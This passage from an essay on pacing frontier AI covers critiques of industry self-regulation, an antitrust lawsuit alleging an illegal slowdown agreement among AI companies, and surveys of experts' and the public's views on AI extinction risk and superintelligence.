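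Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is harmful and wants regulation, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good argument against voluntary promises, and it supports the parts of Amodei's plan that give power to outside auditors and governments.

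Any private agreement to slow down could also break competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). They allege that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

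The subscribers have a point in principle, because a cartel that holds back better products harms customers, whatever its motive. But several executives can support the same policy in public without having agreed to anything, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule. Most of the antitrust experts consulted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same pace for every company would avoid most of the problem. But in September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the president and Congress as in no hurry to act.

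### What experts and the public think

In late 2023, AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of AI specialists, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The difference shows how much these estimates depend on the wording of the question.

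Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI in general. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Experts may know more about what AI can do, but many also earn their living from it.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superhuman AI. Of those polled, 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe with people who never want it. All three surveys came before the mathematical proofs and security incidents of 2026, so opinions may have changed since.
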